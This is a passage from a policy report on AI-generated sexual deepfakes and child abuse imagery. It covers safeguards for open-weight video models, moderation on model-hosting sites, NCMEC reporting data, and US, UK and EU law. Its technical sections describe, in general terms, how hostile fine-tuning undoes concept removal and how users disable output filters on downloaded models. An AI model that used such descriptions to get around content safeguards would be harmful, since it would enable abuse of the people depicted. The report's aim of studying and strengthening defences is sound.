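People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The change is partly due to the choice of site, since some of the earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The classifier that identified celebrities was only 88% accurate on a test of 100 images, but even if all its mistakes were celebrities it failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would still be about 44%. Cui and colleagues think the main technical reason for the increase is that a convincing fake once took around 20 photographs of the person and now takes one.

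### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for all ten models and wrote to the developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, briefly.

| Measure | Models for which developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Data screening | Wan 2.x, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email without details |
| Safeguards added after training | None |
| Tests for sexual content | Cosmos; CogVideoX, by email without details |
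| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | None |
| Staged release (a hosted service before the weights) | None |
| Licence terms against NCII | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

The researchers found no mention of any of these measures for LTX-Video, SeedVR2 or Mochi 1. The most common measure was a licence term, which is hard to enforce on an open-weight model.

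A developer may have done more than it reported. Stability AI made two of the ten models, and its transparency report describes data screening and testing that the technical reports for those models leave out. The researchers also read only English documents, though some of the developers are Chinese. Even so, the lack of information is harmful, because nobody can work out which safeguards reduce abuse without knowing which models had them.

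The most serious gap is the lack of testing after fine-tuning. Testers who only prompt the original model learn how it behaves unmodified, but much of the misuse involves versions that users have fine-tuned. CivitAI hosts thousands of small add-on sets of weights for video models, some made for adult content.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can screen the training data, remove a concept from the finished model, or train the model to resist later fine-tuning. All three methods change the weights, so every downloaded copy includes their effects.

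Data screening made image models harder to misuse but did not prevent misuse. The video model Wan is a less encouraging case. Alibaba says it scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and removed inappropriate material, but Wan still became the leading model for generating adult video. The filter may have missed a lot, or it may have worked until users fine-tuned the model. Outsiders can't tell which, because Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions.

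Gandikota and colleagues tried **concept removal** on Stable Diffusion, but researchers have studied it much less for video than for images. *FADE* (2026) reports that earlier methods suppress a concept equally in every frame, yet the concept can reappear partway through a clip, as a parachute and a breed of dog did in its examples. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and one explicit frame is enough to humiliate someone. *FADE* therefore takes account of individual frames. It also edits the layers through which the user's prompt guides the video, removing several concepts together and covering prompts that describe them in motion.

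Some of the earlier video methods adjust the prompt or the generation process without changing the weights. They may suit a hosted service, but users of an open-weight model can disable them, as they could with Stable Diffusion's old output filter.

Fine-tuning can also undo concept removal quickly. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected image models on unsafe pictures. Gandikota and colleagues' method failed after about two rounds of fine-tuning, and another method failed after about ten.

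An image generator first produces a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder turns into the full image. In one part of their two-part defence, Li and colleagues trained the decoder to return a blank image when the compressed version is unsafe. This works like an output filter, but it is part of the model, so there is no separate program to switch off.

They then trained the model against simulated attackers. The procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model on unsafe images, measures how well the copy can draw unsafe content, and adjusts the original so that future copies will do worse. Let θ be the model's weights, *M*_θ the model, φ a method of fine-tuning and *S*(*p*, *M*) a score for how well model *M* draws request *p*. Training looks for the weights that

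minimise the average of *S*(*p*, φ(*M*_θ)) over unsafe requests *p* and fine-tuning methods φ,

while keeping the average loss of quality on harmless requests below a small limit ε. Without that condition, the easiest solution would be a model that can't draw anything.

The protected model still refused to draw unsafe content after 500 rounds of hostile fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues cite another method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps and still let the model learn from harmless pictures. These are large improvements on two or ten steps, but Stability AI used 1.4 million steps to train Stable Diffusion 2, so an attacker still needs far less training than it would take to build a model from scratch. The results cover only the kinds of attack the researchers tried. Kamachee's team says the same techniques apply to video models, but most of the testing so far has been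 on images.

### CivitAI's ban and the copies

CivitAI prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery from early on, but it hosted models made for pornography and models of real people. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out that users could easily combine the two. A moderator who checked each file separately might find no violation.

The site also runs "bounties", in which users offer rewards for content they want made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some bounties that ask for a real person's likeness. The notice allows only images suitable for work and tells the person depicted how to request removal, which is of little use if they don't know the page exists.

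In May 2025 CivitAI banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. CivitAI gave uploaders a short time before removing their models, and users organised to copy as many as they could. By July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

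Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that models breaking this rule were not hard to find. Some depicted celebrities who were minors when the source pictures were taken. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face left some models up for nearly five months despite several requests, and that others remained after its removals.

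In the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues found working links to 1,451 adult models, nearly all of them on a single archive that they do not name. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once. Copies therefore often survive deletion, but 63% is not the rate at which deletion fails, because the team counted only working links and so excluded any model that had disappeared entirely.

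The ban also does little to protect people who aren't famous. Among the adult models of specific people, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. Someone making a fake of a classmate from one photograph doesn't need a model of that classmate. They can use a general video generator like Wan, which no one's rules classify as a "model of a real person".

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) suggests that sites ban people who upload abusive models as well as deleting the models, because a small group creates many of them. That seems sensible, though it would work better if the sites shared information about banned users. In May 2026 Kamachee's team searched CivitAI and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive models and found over 29,000 results. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so many of these models may be harmless.

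### Tools that run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", tools that people can use in a browser without downloading anything. These blur the distinction between open and closed models, because the weights may be public but users depend on a hosted service that could filter their requests.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the nine image-editing models behind the highest-ranked Hugging Face Spaces in June, using an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven undressed her in response to one plain request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. In a wider audit of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of an output filter, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

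To measure demand, the researchers set up their own Spaces without advertising them as sexual. Even so, 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise a person. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about one request in 20 overall.

These figures may not hold for all Spaces, since people refused elsewhere presumably look for new tools. In the full report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) add that they relied partly on a language model to judge the results and did not examine private Spaces.

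Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company whether it had ever tried, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), and requested answers by 20 August.

On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The group says this shows that detection is feasible. The prototype doesn't quite refute Hugging Face's claim, which was about checking every request in thousands of differently built tools. But the company could avoid that by testing each popular Space as an ordinary user would and suspending those that fail until their operators add a filter. It would have to repeat the tests, because an operator can change a Space after it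 passes.

### Whether partial safeguards help

These safeguards may seem pointless when many people already have Wan on their computers, and people who want to make NCII will use a model whose developer didn't screen its data. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

They reply that most people use what is easy to find and run, so a safeguard that adds work can reduce abuse even if a determined person gets past it. They cite research showing that search engines reduced online piracy by ranking pirate sites lower. Legal sales also rose by 11% to 14% after links to pirated copies were removed, even though the copies still existed.

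The piracy analogy supports the general point about effort but is weak as a prediction. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, and the sales figures measure those purchases. There is no legal version of a sexual deepfake made without consent, so film sales can't show how many would-be abusers would give up. A single fake can also do lasting damage to the person in it, whereas a studio loses very little from one pirated copy.

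Safeguards that make fakes harder to produce do less good when a few skilled volunteers make them for everyone else. On the 4chan board, most people who asked for fakes did not know how to make them, and a small group made them on request. The most prolific member produced 780, about 3% of the total.

Grok provides better evidence than piracy that effort limits misuse. Wan and Stable Diffusion were both freely available in December 2025, yet the number of sexualised images on X rose into the millions when people could make them by replying to a post, and fell sharply when X restricted the feature. Most of those users had evidently not installed an open-weight model. Cui and colleagues see the same effect in their data, where images outnumber videos by about two to one. They attribute this partly to cost, since generating a clip through a paid service costs about 17 times as much as generating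 an image.

Safeguards on newer models also matter. Stable Diffusion XL came out in 2023, when version 1 was already widely used, but it still became the most common base for models shared on the 4chan board. If its developer had made it as bad at generating adult content as version 2, some of those users would have stayed with an older, less capable model. This argument is stronger for video because there is still plenty of room for improvement, with most of the video fakes on the board lasting only five to eight seconds. For still images, existing models may already be good enough for most abusers.

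Kamachee and colleagues say that open weights keep control of AI from being concentrated in a few companies and make independent safety research possible, and they don't argue against open release. Much of the research on image safeguards depended on this openness. Rando's team could examine Stable Diffusion's filter only because its code was public, and Li's team needed access to a model to test its defence against fine-tuning. People can also run an open model privately and cheaply and adapt it to uses its developer never considered, including consensual adult work.

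Most of the measures that the ten developers did not mention are compatible with these benefits. Screening data and testing a fine-tuned copy cost money and delay a release, and strict screening can make a model worse at drawing people, as Stability AI discovered. A developer who takes these steps alone risks losing users to a competitor. Hosting sites could reduce that risk by asking the developers of every video model they list for the same tests.

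## Reporting through the CyberTipline and removal requests from victims

When someone makes an abusive picture with a downloaded model, no provider sees it happen. The first chance to respond comes when the picture reaches an online service that scans for such material or a person who recognises it. Online services report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and victims can ask websites to remove sexual images of themselves. Both routes also apply to pictures that got past a closed model's filters.

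### From detection to the police

When hash matching flags a known abuse image that a user has uploaded to a hosted image generator, the company decides whether a person should look at the file before it sends a report. Runway, which makes video generators, has staff review everything its systems flag and reports what they confirm, according to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). It sent 516 reports in 2025. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a mix of automated systems and human review, with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

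The company sends NCMEC a report, ideally with the file and what it knows about the account. NCMEC staff label the type of content, estimate the child's age and try to work out where the offence took place, so that they can refer the report to the right police force. If another company later reports the same file, NCMEC's systems match its hash, so staff don't have to view it again. This saves a lot of work, because fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

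The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of them because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. About 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, so the system also supplies leads to police in other countries. Techdirt wrote in July 2026 that police had arrested a number of people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC.

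### What the law requires and what makes a report useful

US companies must report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to look for it, so a company that scans nothing will have little to report. Using NCMEC's hash list is also voluntary. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to its 12.1 million hashes, while just over 300 companies sent reports during the year.

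The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. It also made companies preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to ask for evidence. The largest services can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones, up from $150,000 and $300,000.

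Companies still have a lot of freedom over what they include in a report. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, usually details about the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if it lacks such details or concerns a widely shared image that companies have already reported many times. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports had too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence happened.

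NCMEC named 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports. Four of them provide generative AI: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI. Reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026, which suggests that at least some of the missing information was available all along.

### The 1.5 million AI-related reports

NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. About 1.1 million came from Amazon's scan of training data, and nearly all of those were false matches. NCMEC divides the rest into six groups. The shares in the table are calculated from NCMEC's rounded figures.

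| What the report concerned | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 44% |
| AI involved, but not clear how | 133,000 | 40% |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 9% |
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000 | 4% |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 2% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 1% |

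Only about 2% of these reports clearly concern finished AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's annual report gives a much larger figure, 182,000, for people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which matches the total of the first, third and fifth rows. Four fifths of those come from the first row, where the user typed no request. Someone who uploads an abuse image to a chatbot without instructions may well have committed a crime, but it isn't obvious that they were trying to make a new image. The 182,000 figure is therefore more convincing as a count of reports about offenders using AI services than of attempts to generate CSAM.

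Subtracting Amazon's reports from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000, but the six groups add up to only about 330,000. Each group's figure is a minimum, apparently rounded down to the nearest thousand, so rounding could explain only about 6,000 of the missing 70,000. NCMEC does not explain the difference.

Amazon's retraction of 1,093,671 reports has not visibly changed these totals. NCMEC's annual report still includes Amazon's reports in both the 1.5 million and the overall 21.3 million. Removing the retracted reports would lower the overall total by about 5%. EconoTimes's November 2026 figure of "more than 400,000" could be a revised total or the old one without Amazon's reports.

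The growth rate also depends on how we count Amazon's reports. The published totals rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, or about 22-fold. Excluding Amazon's reports from only the 2025 total reduces this to about sixfold. But Amazon's AI division also sent 30,759 reports in 2024, as Pfefferkorn points out. If all of those counted as AI-related, the other companies and the public sent about 36,000 that year, and their reports grew between 9-fold and 11-fold. The increase in reports is large by any of these calculations, but some of it may come from more companies looking for the material.

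### Why NCMEC finds more AI-generated files than companies do

When companies report a file, they can mark it as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos this way, while NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 as AI-generated, about 14 times as many.

The reporting form's lack of this option before October 2023 explains little of the gap, because NCMEC received only 4,700 AI-related reports in all of 2023. The gap more likely exists because companies often detect files without examining how they were made. A hash match shows that a picture is on a list, but not whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. A social network that finds an abuse image also has no record of the image being generated, unlike the company whose model produced it.

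NCMEC's count is probably too low as well. Companies sent 61.8 million files in 2025, many of them duplicates, and NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million. Staff can also mistake a realistic fake for a photograph, or the reverse, and NCMEC gives no error rate.

Without a label marking a file as AI-generated, police may spend time searching for a child who does not exist. But many generated images show real children, so a labeled file may still involve a child who needs protection. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child. Investigators therefore need to know both whether a file is AI-generated and whether it shows a real child. OpenAI's new classifier could help with the first question.

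### What OpenAI's rising count can show

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports, 69% more, covering 126,226 pieces of content.

The number of reports can be higher than the number of separate incidents, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or picture and also counts the supplementary reports it files when it learns more about a serious case. The number of pieces of content can include duplicates, because the same picture may turn up in different accounts.

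Even if OpenAI had counted each incident once, the total would depend on both the amount of misuse and the share that OpenAI detects. If misuse stayed the same and the share detected rose from 50% to 84.5%, reports would increase by 69%. They would increase by the same amount if the share detected stayed the same and misuse rose by 69%, or if both rose by 30% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Misuse can rise without a larger share of users offending, since a service with more users will usually have more offenders.

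A change in the rules can affect the number of reports even more. According to NCMEC, online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the REPORT Act made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new requirement, not to a twelvefold increase in trafficking.

The number of reports a company files is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous or safe its models are. Runway's 516 reports could mean that it has fewer offenders, fewer users or less sensitive detection than OpenAI. We could compare companies better if they all published the number of accounts involved, the number of uploads they checked and how they detected each case. Separating uploads of existing CSAM from attempts to make new images would also help, because only the attempts test the generator's safeguards.

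OpenAI's detection also has a large effect on the national figures. Pfefferkorn notes that the company was second only to Amazon in AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Its 75,000 reports made up about 71% of the 105,000 that did not come from Amazon, so a change in OpenAI's classifier could look like a national trend.

### When a person reports an image

Because consent isn't visible in a picture, companies often depend on the person depicted to report non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

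The simplest way to report abusive content is through the service that generated it. Runway's website has a link for reporting content that people think came from its tools, and Amazon lets customers of its generative products report possible CSAM. The company that runs the generator can close the user's account and improve its filters, but only the websites hosting copies of an image can remove them, so a victim may have to contact several companies. It is easier to identify the generator if the image carries a mark of its origin. Amazon has a tool that checks images for the watermark its own image models add.

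Reports that people have checked can be very accurate. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation sent Amazon 676 notifications of possible CSAM in 2025, and Amazon confirmed 595 pieces of content as CSAM. If each notification concerned one piece of content, 88% were correct, compared with 0.4% of the matches in Amazon's web scan. The comparison is a little unfair because the scan covered billions of items that nobody had reported.

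Members of the public sent about 170,000 of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, or 0.8%, far fewer than automatic systems did. Just over 5,700 came directly from victims, more than twice as many as in 2024. Some of these victims may have worried about sending NCMEC an illegal image, even one of themselves. The REPORT Act protects them and their representatives from lawsuits and criminal charges over such reports, except in cases of misconduct.

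Children in other countries also report fakes of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves and said someone had faked or manipulated the images.

### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit

Until recently, US websites could often decide how quickly to handle complaints about NCII. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish such images and gave platforms a deadline for removing them. According to CyberScoop, police could enforce the criminal part immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the removal rule since 19 May 2026.

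A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A valid request must be signed, identify the image and where to find it, state in good faith that the person depicted did not consent, and give contact details. The rule covers real images and digital forgeries. The FTC's guide for businesses adds that victims do not need an account on the platform to make a request, and advises companies to give each request a tracking number and to explain any refusal.

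The rule applies to most websites and apps where people share their own content, but not to email or broadband providers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). The FTC (2026) can seek a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation. Shortly before the deadline, the agency reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties.

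The FTC then turned to sites that make the fakes. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC warned the 12 sites because they gave people no way to request removal. Its letters treat these sites as platforms under the Act. The letters put some pressure on the sites, but a removal form is a weak safeguard because the person in the photograph usually doesn't know that someone has uploaded it, and the user can download the result before anyone complains.

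The 48-hour limit is an improvement for victims who find an image on a large platform. In January 2026, many of the sexualised images of children that Grok had posted on X stayed public for at least a week after researchers identified them. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices to websites in 2025, and the websites took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image, although these notices go to many kinds of site and cover some content that may be legal.

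It is harder to tell whether platforms now meet the deadline. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, directs people to a complaint site if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. Complaints can reveal individual failures, but measuring how often platforms miss the deadline would also require knowing how many valid requests they received.

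### Hashes supplied by victims

Asking each website separately to remove an image is slow, and a victim may have to look at the image again every time. Two services let victims supply a hash of the image that many platforms can use to find copies. NCMEC's Take It Down, which is separate from the Take It Down Act, covers sexual or nude images taken before the person turned 18. StopNCII covers images of adults.

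The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates its hash. The service receives only the hash, not the image, and passes the hash on to participating platforms. If a platform finds a file with a matching hash, it can review and remove the file, or block it when someone tries to upload it. Victims can use the service before the image has spread, for example when someone is threatening to publish it.

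In 2025 NCMEC's service received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. This is far more than the 5,700 reports that victims sent to the CyberTipline, perhaps because the service is anonymous and victims don't have to show anyone the picture. The number of requests doesn't measure how many images platforms found or blocked.

This method works less well against AI-generated fakes. Victims need a copy of the picture to calculate its hash, and those who have only heard that a fake exists may not have one. The hash of the original clothed photograph usually won't match that of a nude fake made from it. The offender can also make another fake from the same photograph in seconds, and it will have a different hash. The Act's rule on identical copies doesn't cover new fakes either, so the victim must make a new request for each one. A service could catch more fakes by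 recognising the victim's face, but it would need to scan everyone's pictures for faces, which raises privacy problems.

Participation is also voluntary. The FTC encourages companies to share hashes of removed images with both services, but a site that exists to spread NCII has no reason to join.

### What victims cannot report

All these methods act after someone has made the image, and often after others have seen it. Even if a platform always met the 48-hour limit, classmates could have two days to save a picture and pass it on. For the person depicted, preventing the image from being generated is much better than removing it afterward.

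Victims also have to know that an image exists. Fakes posted under a woman's own photo on X were easy for her to find, but she may never learn of those shared in a private chat or on an obscure forum. An image that its maker keeps to himself may cause her no visible harm, but it is a violation she can't report, and he can publish it years later. The number of complaints is therefore especially misleading for tools that people use in private.

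User reports can still help people other than those who file them. If ten people report fakes with the same origin mark, the provider can look for the requests that produced the fakes and fix the problem for everyone.

### The risk of removing too much

A rule that makes removal quick for victims also makes it easier to get lawful material removed by falsely claiming to be a victim. That material might include an adult performer's own work or a news report with a nude image. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, notes that a single complaint can establish a violation if it shows that a platform received a valid request and left the image up.

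The possible penalty gives platforms a strong reason to remove anything doubtful. If a platform thought a request had only a 1% chance of being genuine, and refusing a genuine request always led to the full penalty, keeping the image up would cost $531 on average, which is more than most posts are worth to the company. The true expected cost is lower because the FTC will not catch every violation. But removing the image costs almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith.

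One reply is that the law covers a narrow range of images, which excludes obvious fakes such as a cartoon of a politician. The requirements for a valid request also discourage careless complaints. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) stresses that the duty to remove an image begins only when the platform receives a valid request. These limits help if moderators have time to apply them, but 48 hours may be too short to find out who is telling the truth, and a dishonest person can sign a false statement.

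A stronger reply is that a platform can restore a lawful picture it wrongly removed, but a victim can't recall copies that people saved while the platform was deciding. This justifies removing the image first in most uncertain cases. But this argument holds only if the person who posted the image can get it back, and the Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal. The FTC's advice about explaining decisions concerns the person who asked for removal. Platforms could reduce the harm from wrongful removals by also notifying the person who posted the image, and by having someone review the case again if that person objects.

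## Company commitments and the laws on testing and release

CyberTipline reports and removal requests deal with abusive images that already exist. Until recently, companies mostly decided for themselves how to build and test generators to keep them from making such images. In April 2024, ten companies made public promises about how they would do this. Britain has since passed a law that lets ministers authorise people to test models for CSAM, and the European Union has banned some of the AI systems that make CSAM or sexual deepfakes.

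### The Safety by Design principles

Thorn (2024) and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, wrote the nine Safety by Design principles with some of the companies that signed up to them. Amazon, Anthropic, CivitAI, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed up in April, and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, followed in July. The principles cover three stages.

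| Stage | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Develop | Keep CSAM out of training data and report any they confirm; test models for the ability to produce it, within the law; mark generated content in ways that resist tampering |
| Deploy | Detect abusive requests and results, and let users report them; assess models before hosting them; encourage developers to take responsibility for safety, for example by publishing child-safety information about their models |
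| Maintain | Remove abusive models and "nudify" services from platforms and search results; invest in research; fight CSAM on their own platforms |

These promises concern children, so a company could keep all of them and still offer a tool that digitally undresses adults. They also apply only to the companies that made them, which did not include xAI, Alibaba or Hugging Face when Thorn published its first annual report in October 2025.

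Under the principle on training data, companies promised to remove CSAM and to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the data for image, video and audio generators, because a model may combine the two. The principle doesn't specify which of the two to remove or how thorough the removal must be, even though the best detectors miss many depictions of children in a large dataset.

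Metaphysic, which makes realistic video for film studios, uses software to keep sexual content apart from depictions of children. It reports that its detectors of sexual content are about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools perform worse. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because, if one clip in 100 were sexual, software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Metaphysic also has people review every item, and its contracts require studios to get consent from the people shown. A developer that collects billions of pictures from the web cannot review every picture or get consent from everyone shown.

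### What the companies disclosed

The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025) in *Safety by Design*, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey from Thorn or link to their own report. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI provided only links, Anthropic and Google did both, and the other six answered the survey. Thorn did not audit any of the information.

Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn publish an analysis of what they had yet to do. In the chapter on developing models, this analysis appears only for CivitAI, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. CivitAI and Invoke don't train their own models, so Thorn's finding of no gap in how they screen training data means little. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, the chapter contains only what the companies chose to say.

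OpenAI addresses training data in a single sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data. Google describes hash matching and classifiers, and says it found and reported "a number of instances" of CSAM in training datasets in 2025. Google also wrote more than 19,000 hostile prompts for child-safety tests and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, but the report doesn't give the share of responses that broke Google's rules. Anthropic, whose models did not generate images, was still setting up hash matching for its training data about a year after it signed.

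Meta filters its datasets for CSAM but exempts some sources, including platforms that appear to screen for it themselves. Thiel's study of LAION-5B shows the weakness of this exemption, since some of the abuse images he found were on large social networks that scan for CSAM.

Mistral AI reports that it has checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other sexual exploitation of children. According to a footnote, the figure refers to its general filter for adult content. Such a filter can miss exploitative images of children that contain no nudity, and Mistral AI did not disclose how well its classifiers work. The company also relies on Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the principles, to generate images for its users.

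Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary published with the report, lists common steps companies had taken: filtering training datasets, blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removing hundreds of abusive models and sending reports to NCMEC. Thorn concludes that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The totals show that companies acted, but judging effectiveness would also require knowing how many attempts succeeded.

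Thorn found that too many companies used general nudity filters where they needed tools made for CSAM, and too few had a plan for models that combine children with sexual content. Few open-weight releases had any lasting mark of origin. Hosting sites and search engines did not consistently check models or hide nudify tools. Thorn also found no meaningful measures to stop people from using AI coding tools to build new nudify apps.

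### Stability AI's clean scan

Stability AI published more detail than several other companies. It reported the amount of CSAM found in a subset of its current training data as "0%", but did not say how many images it scanned or how it chose them. It used hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation.

The size of the subset matters because known abuse images are so rare. LAION removed 2,236 links from a dataset of 5.85 billion, or about one in 2.6 million. Suppose Stability AI's data had the same rate and its scan recognised every one of these images. The chance of finding none in a random sample of a million images would be

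(1 − 1 ÷ 2,616,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 68%.

With ten million images, the chance would fall to about 2%. The same result could be almost worthless or fairly reassuring, depending on the number of images. It also applies only to current data, not to the data used to train older models that people still use.

| Stability AI's statement | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The scan found no CSAM | Very little, because the company doesn't identify the subset |
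| Tests with adult sexual prompts revealed no child-safety problems in any model | How the open-weight models respond to similar prompts, but not the original test, because the prompts and the pass mark are secret |
| The hosted service adds C2PA metadata to pictures and videos | Whether a generated file contains it |
| The company sent 13 reports to NCMEC | The total, if NCMEC confirms it, but not how much abuse the filters missed |

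Stability AI admits that its open-weight models add no mark of origin to what they generate, so pictures made with them on private computers lack one. It says the other watermarks it tried made pictures worse.

An independent auditor could fill many of these gaps without publishing the data. The auditor would need to find out what share of the data the company scanned, run the hash lists on the rest and test the classifiers on a sample. None of this requires making new abuse images, but testing whether the finished model can produce CSAM is legally much harder.

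### Testing for images that are illegal to make

A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM has created CSAM. Meta told Thorn that US federal law prohibits creating or attempting to create it, even to test or train a safety system. Google likewise limits its tests to what the law permits.

Developers therefore use substitute tests, such as Stability AI's prompts for adult nudity. If a model readily produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, its developer has good reason to worry. But a model that refuses adult nudity could still comply with a request that the testers were not allowed to try. The British police unit tested Stable Diffusion 3 directly, which provided better evidence than a substitute test could. However, Stability AI doesn't say how many attempts the unit made or whether it fine-tuned the model first, as an offender might.

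In October 2025 Thorn was still asking governments to permit partnerships for this kind of testing. US law bars AI developers, with narrow exceptions, from holding child sexual abuse images, so a US company that runs its own tests for CSAM faces a serious legal risk, whatever its motives.

Britain has created an exception for testing through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026 and includes a "technology testing defence". A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Hanson (2025) explains in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a minister's letter on the amendments, that the plan also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

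According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), testing under the Act cannot start until ministers permit it through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. Most of the Act also takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. Only certain provisions began on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A developer without authorisation cannot rely on the defence, even though the Act has passed.

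The exception will matter more once Britain's new offence for abuse-image generators takes effect. It was not yet in force by late August. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool meant for creating CSAM can lead to five years in prison. A "tool" can be a program, a service or electronic information, which would presumably include a fine-tuned model. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can let organisations possess such generators for testing. A website operator that unknowingly stores one for a user commits no offence if it removes the file promptly after learning what it is.

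Direct testing creates new abuse images, which may resemble real children, and people may have to look at some of them. If the successful prompts leaked, offenders could use them. These are good reasons to restrict testing to a few supervised organisations, have classifiers judge most results and delete the images afterwards. They are weaker reasons to ban testing altogether, because offenders will try the same model after its release and won't tell the developer what they find.

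Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners also think the British plan doesn't go far enough and want mandatory safeguards. Permission to test helps conscientious developers, but it doesn't require testing by developers who would rather not know the results.

### What the EU has banned

The EU made some safeguards a legal duty less than a year after the Grok scandal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and they took effect on 2 December 2026.

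One rule covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. Making this material is lawful only with the person's explicit consent. The other rule covers systems that make or alter CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

The prohibition on intimate material does not cover cartoons, images of people nobody could identify, or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. It therefore does not cover most bikini pictures of adults, or many of the three million sexualised images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate attributed to Grok. It probably would not cover the fetish videos that strangers made with a journalist's likeness in Sora either.

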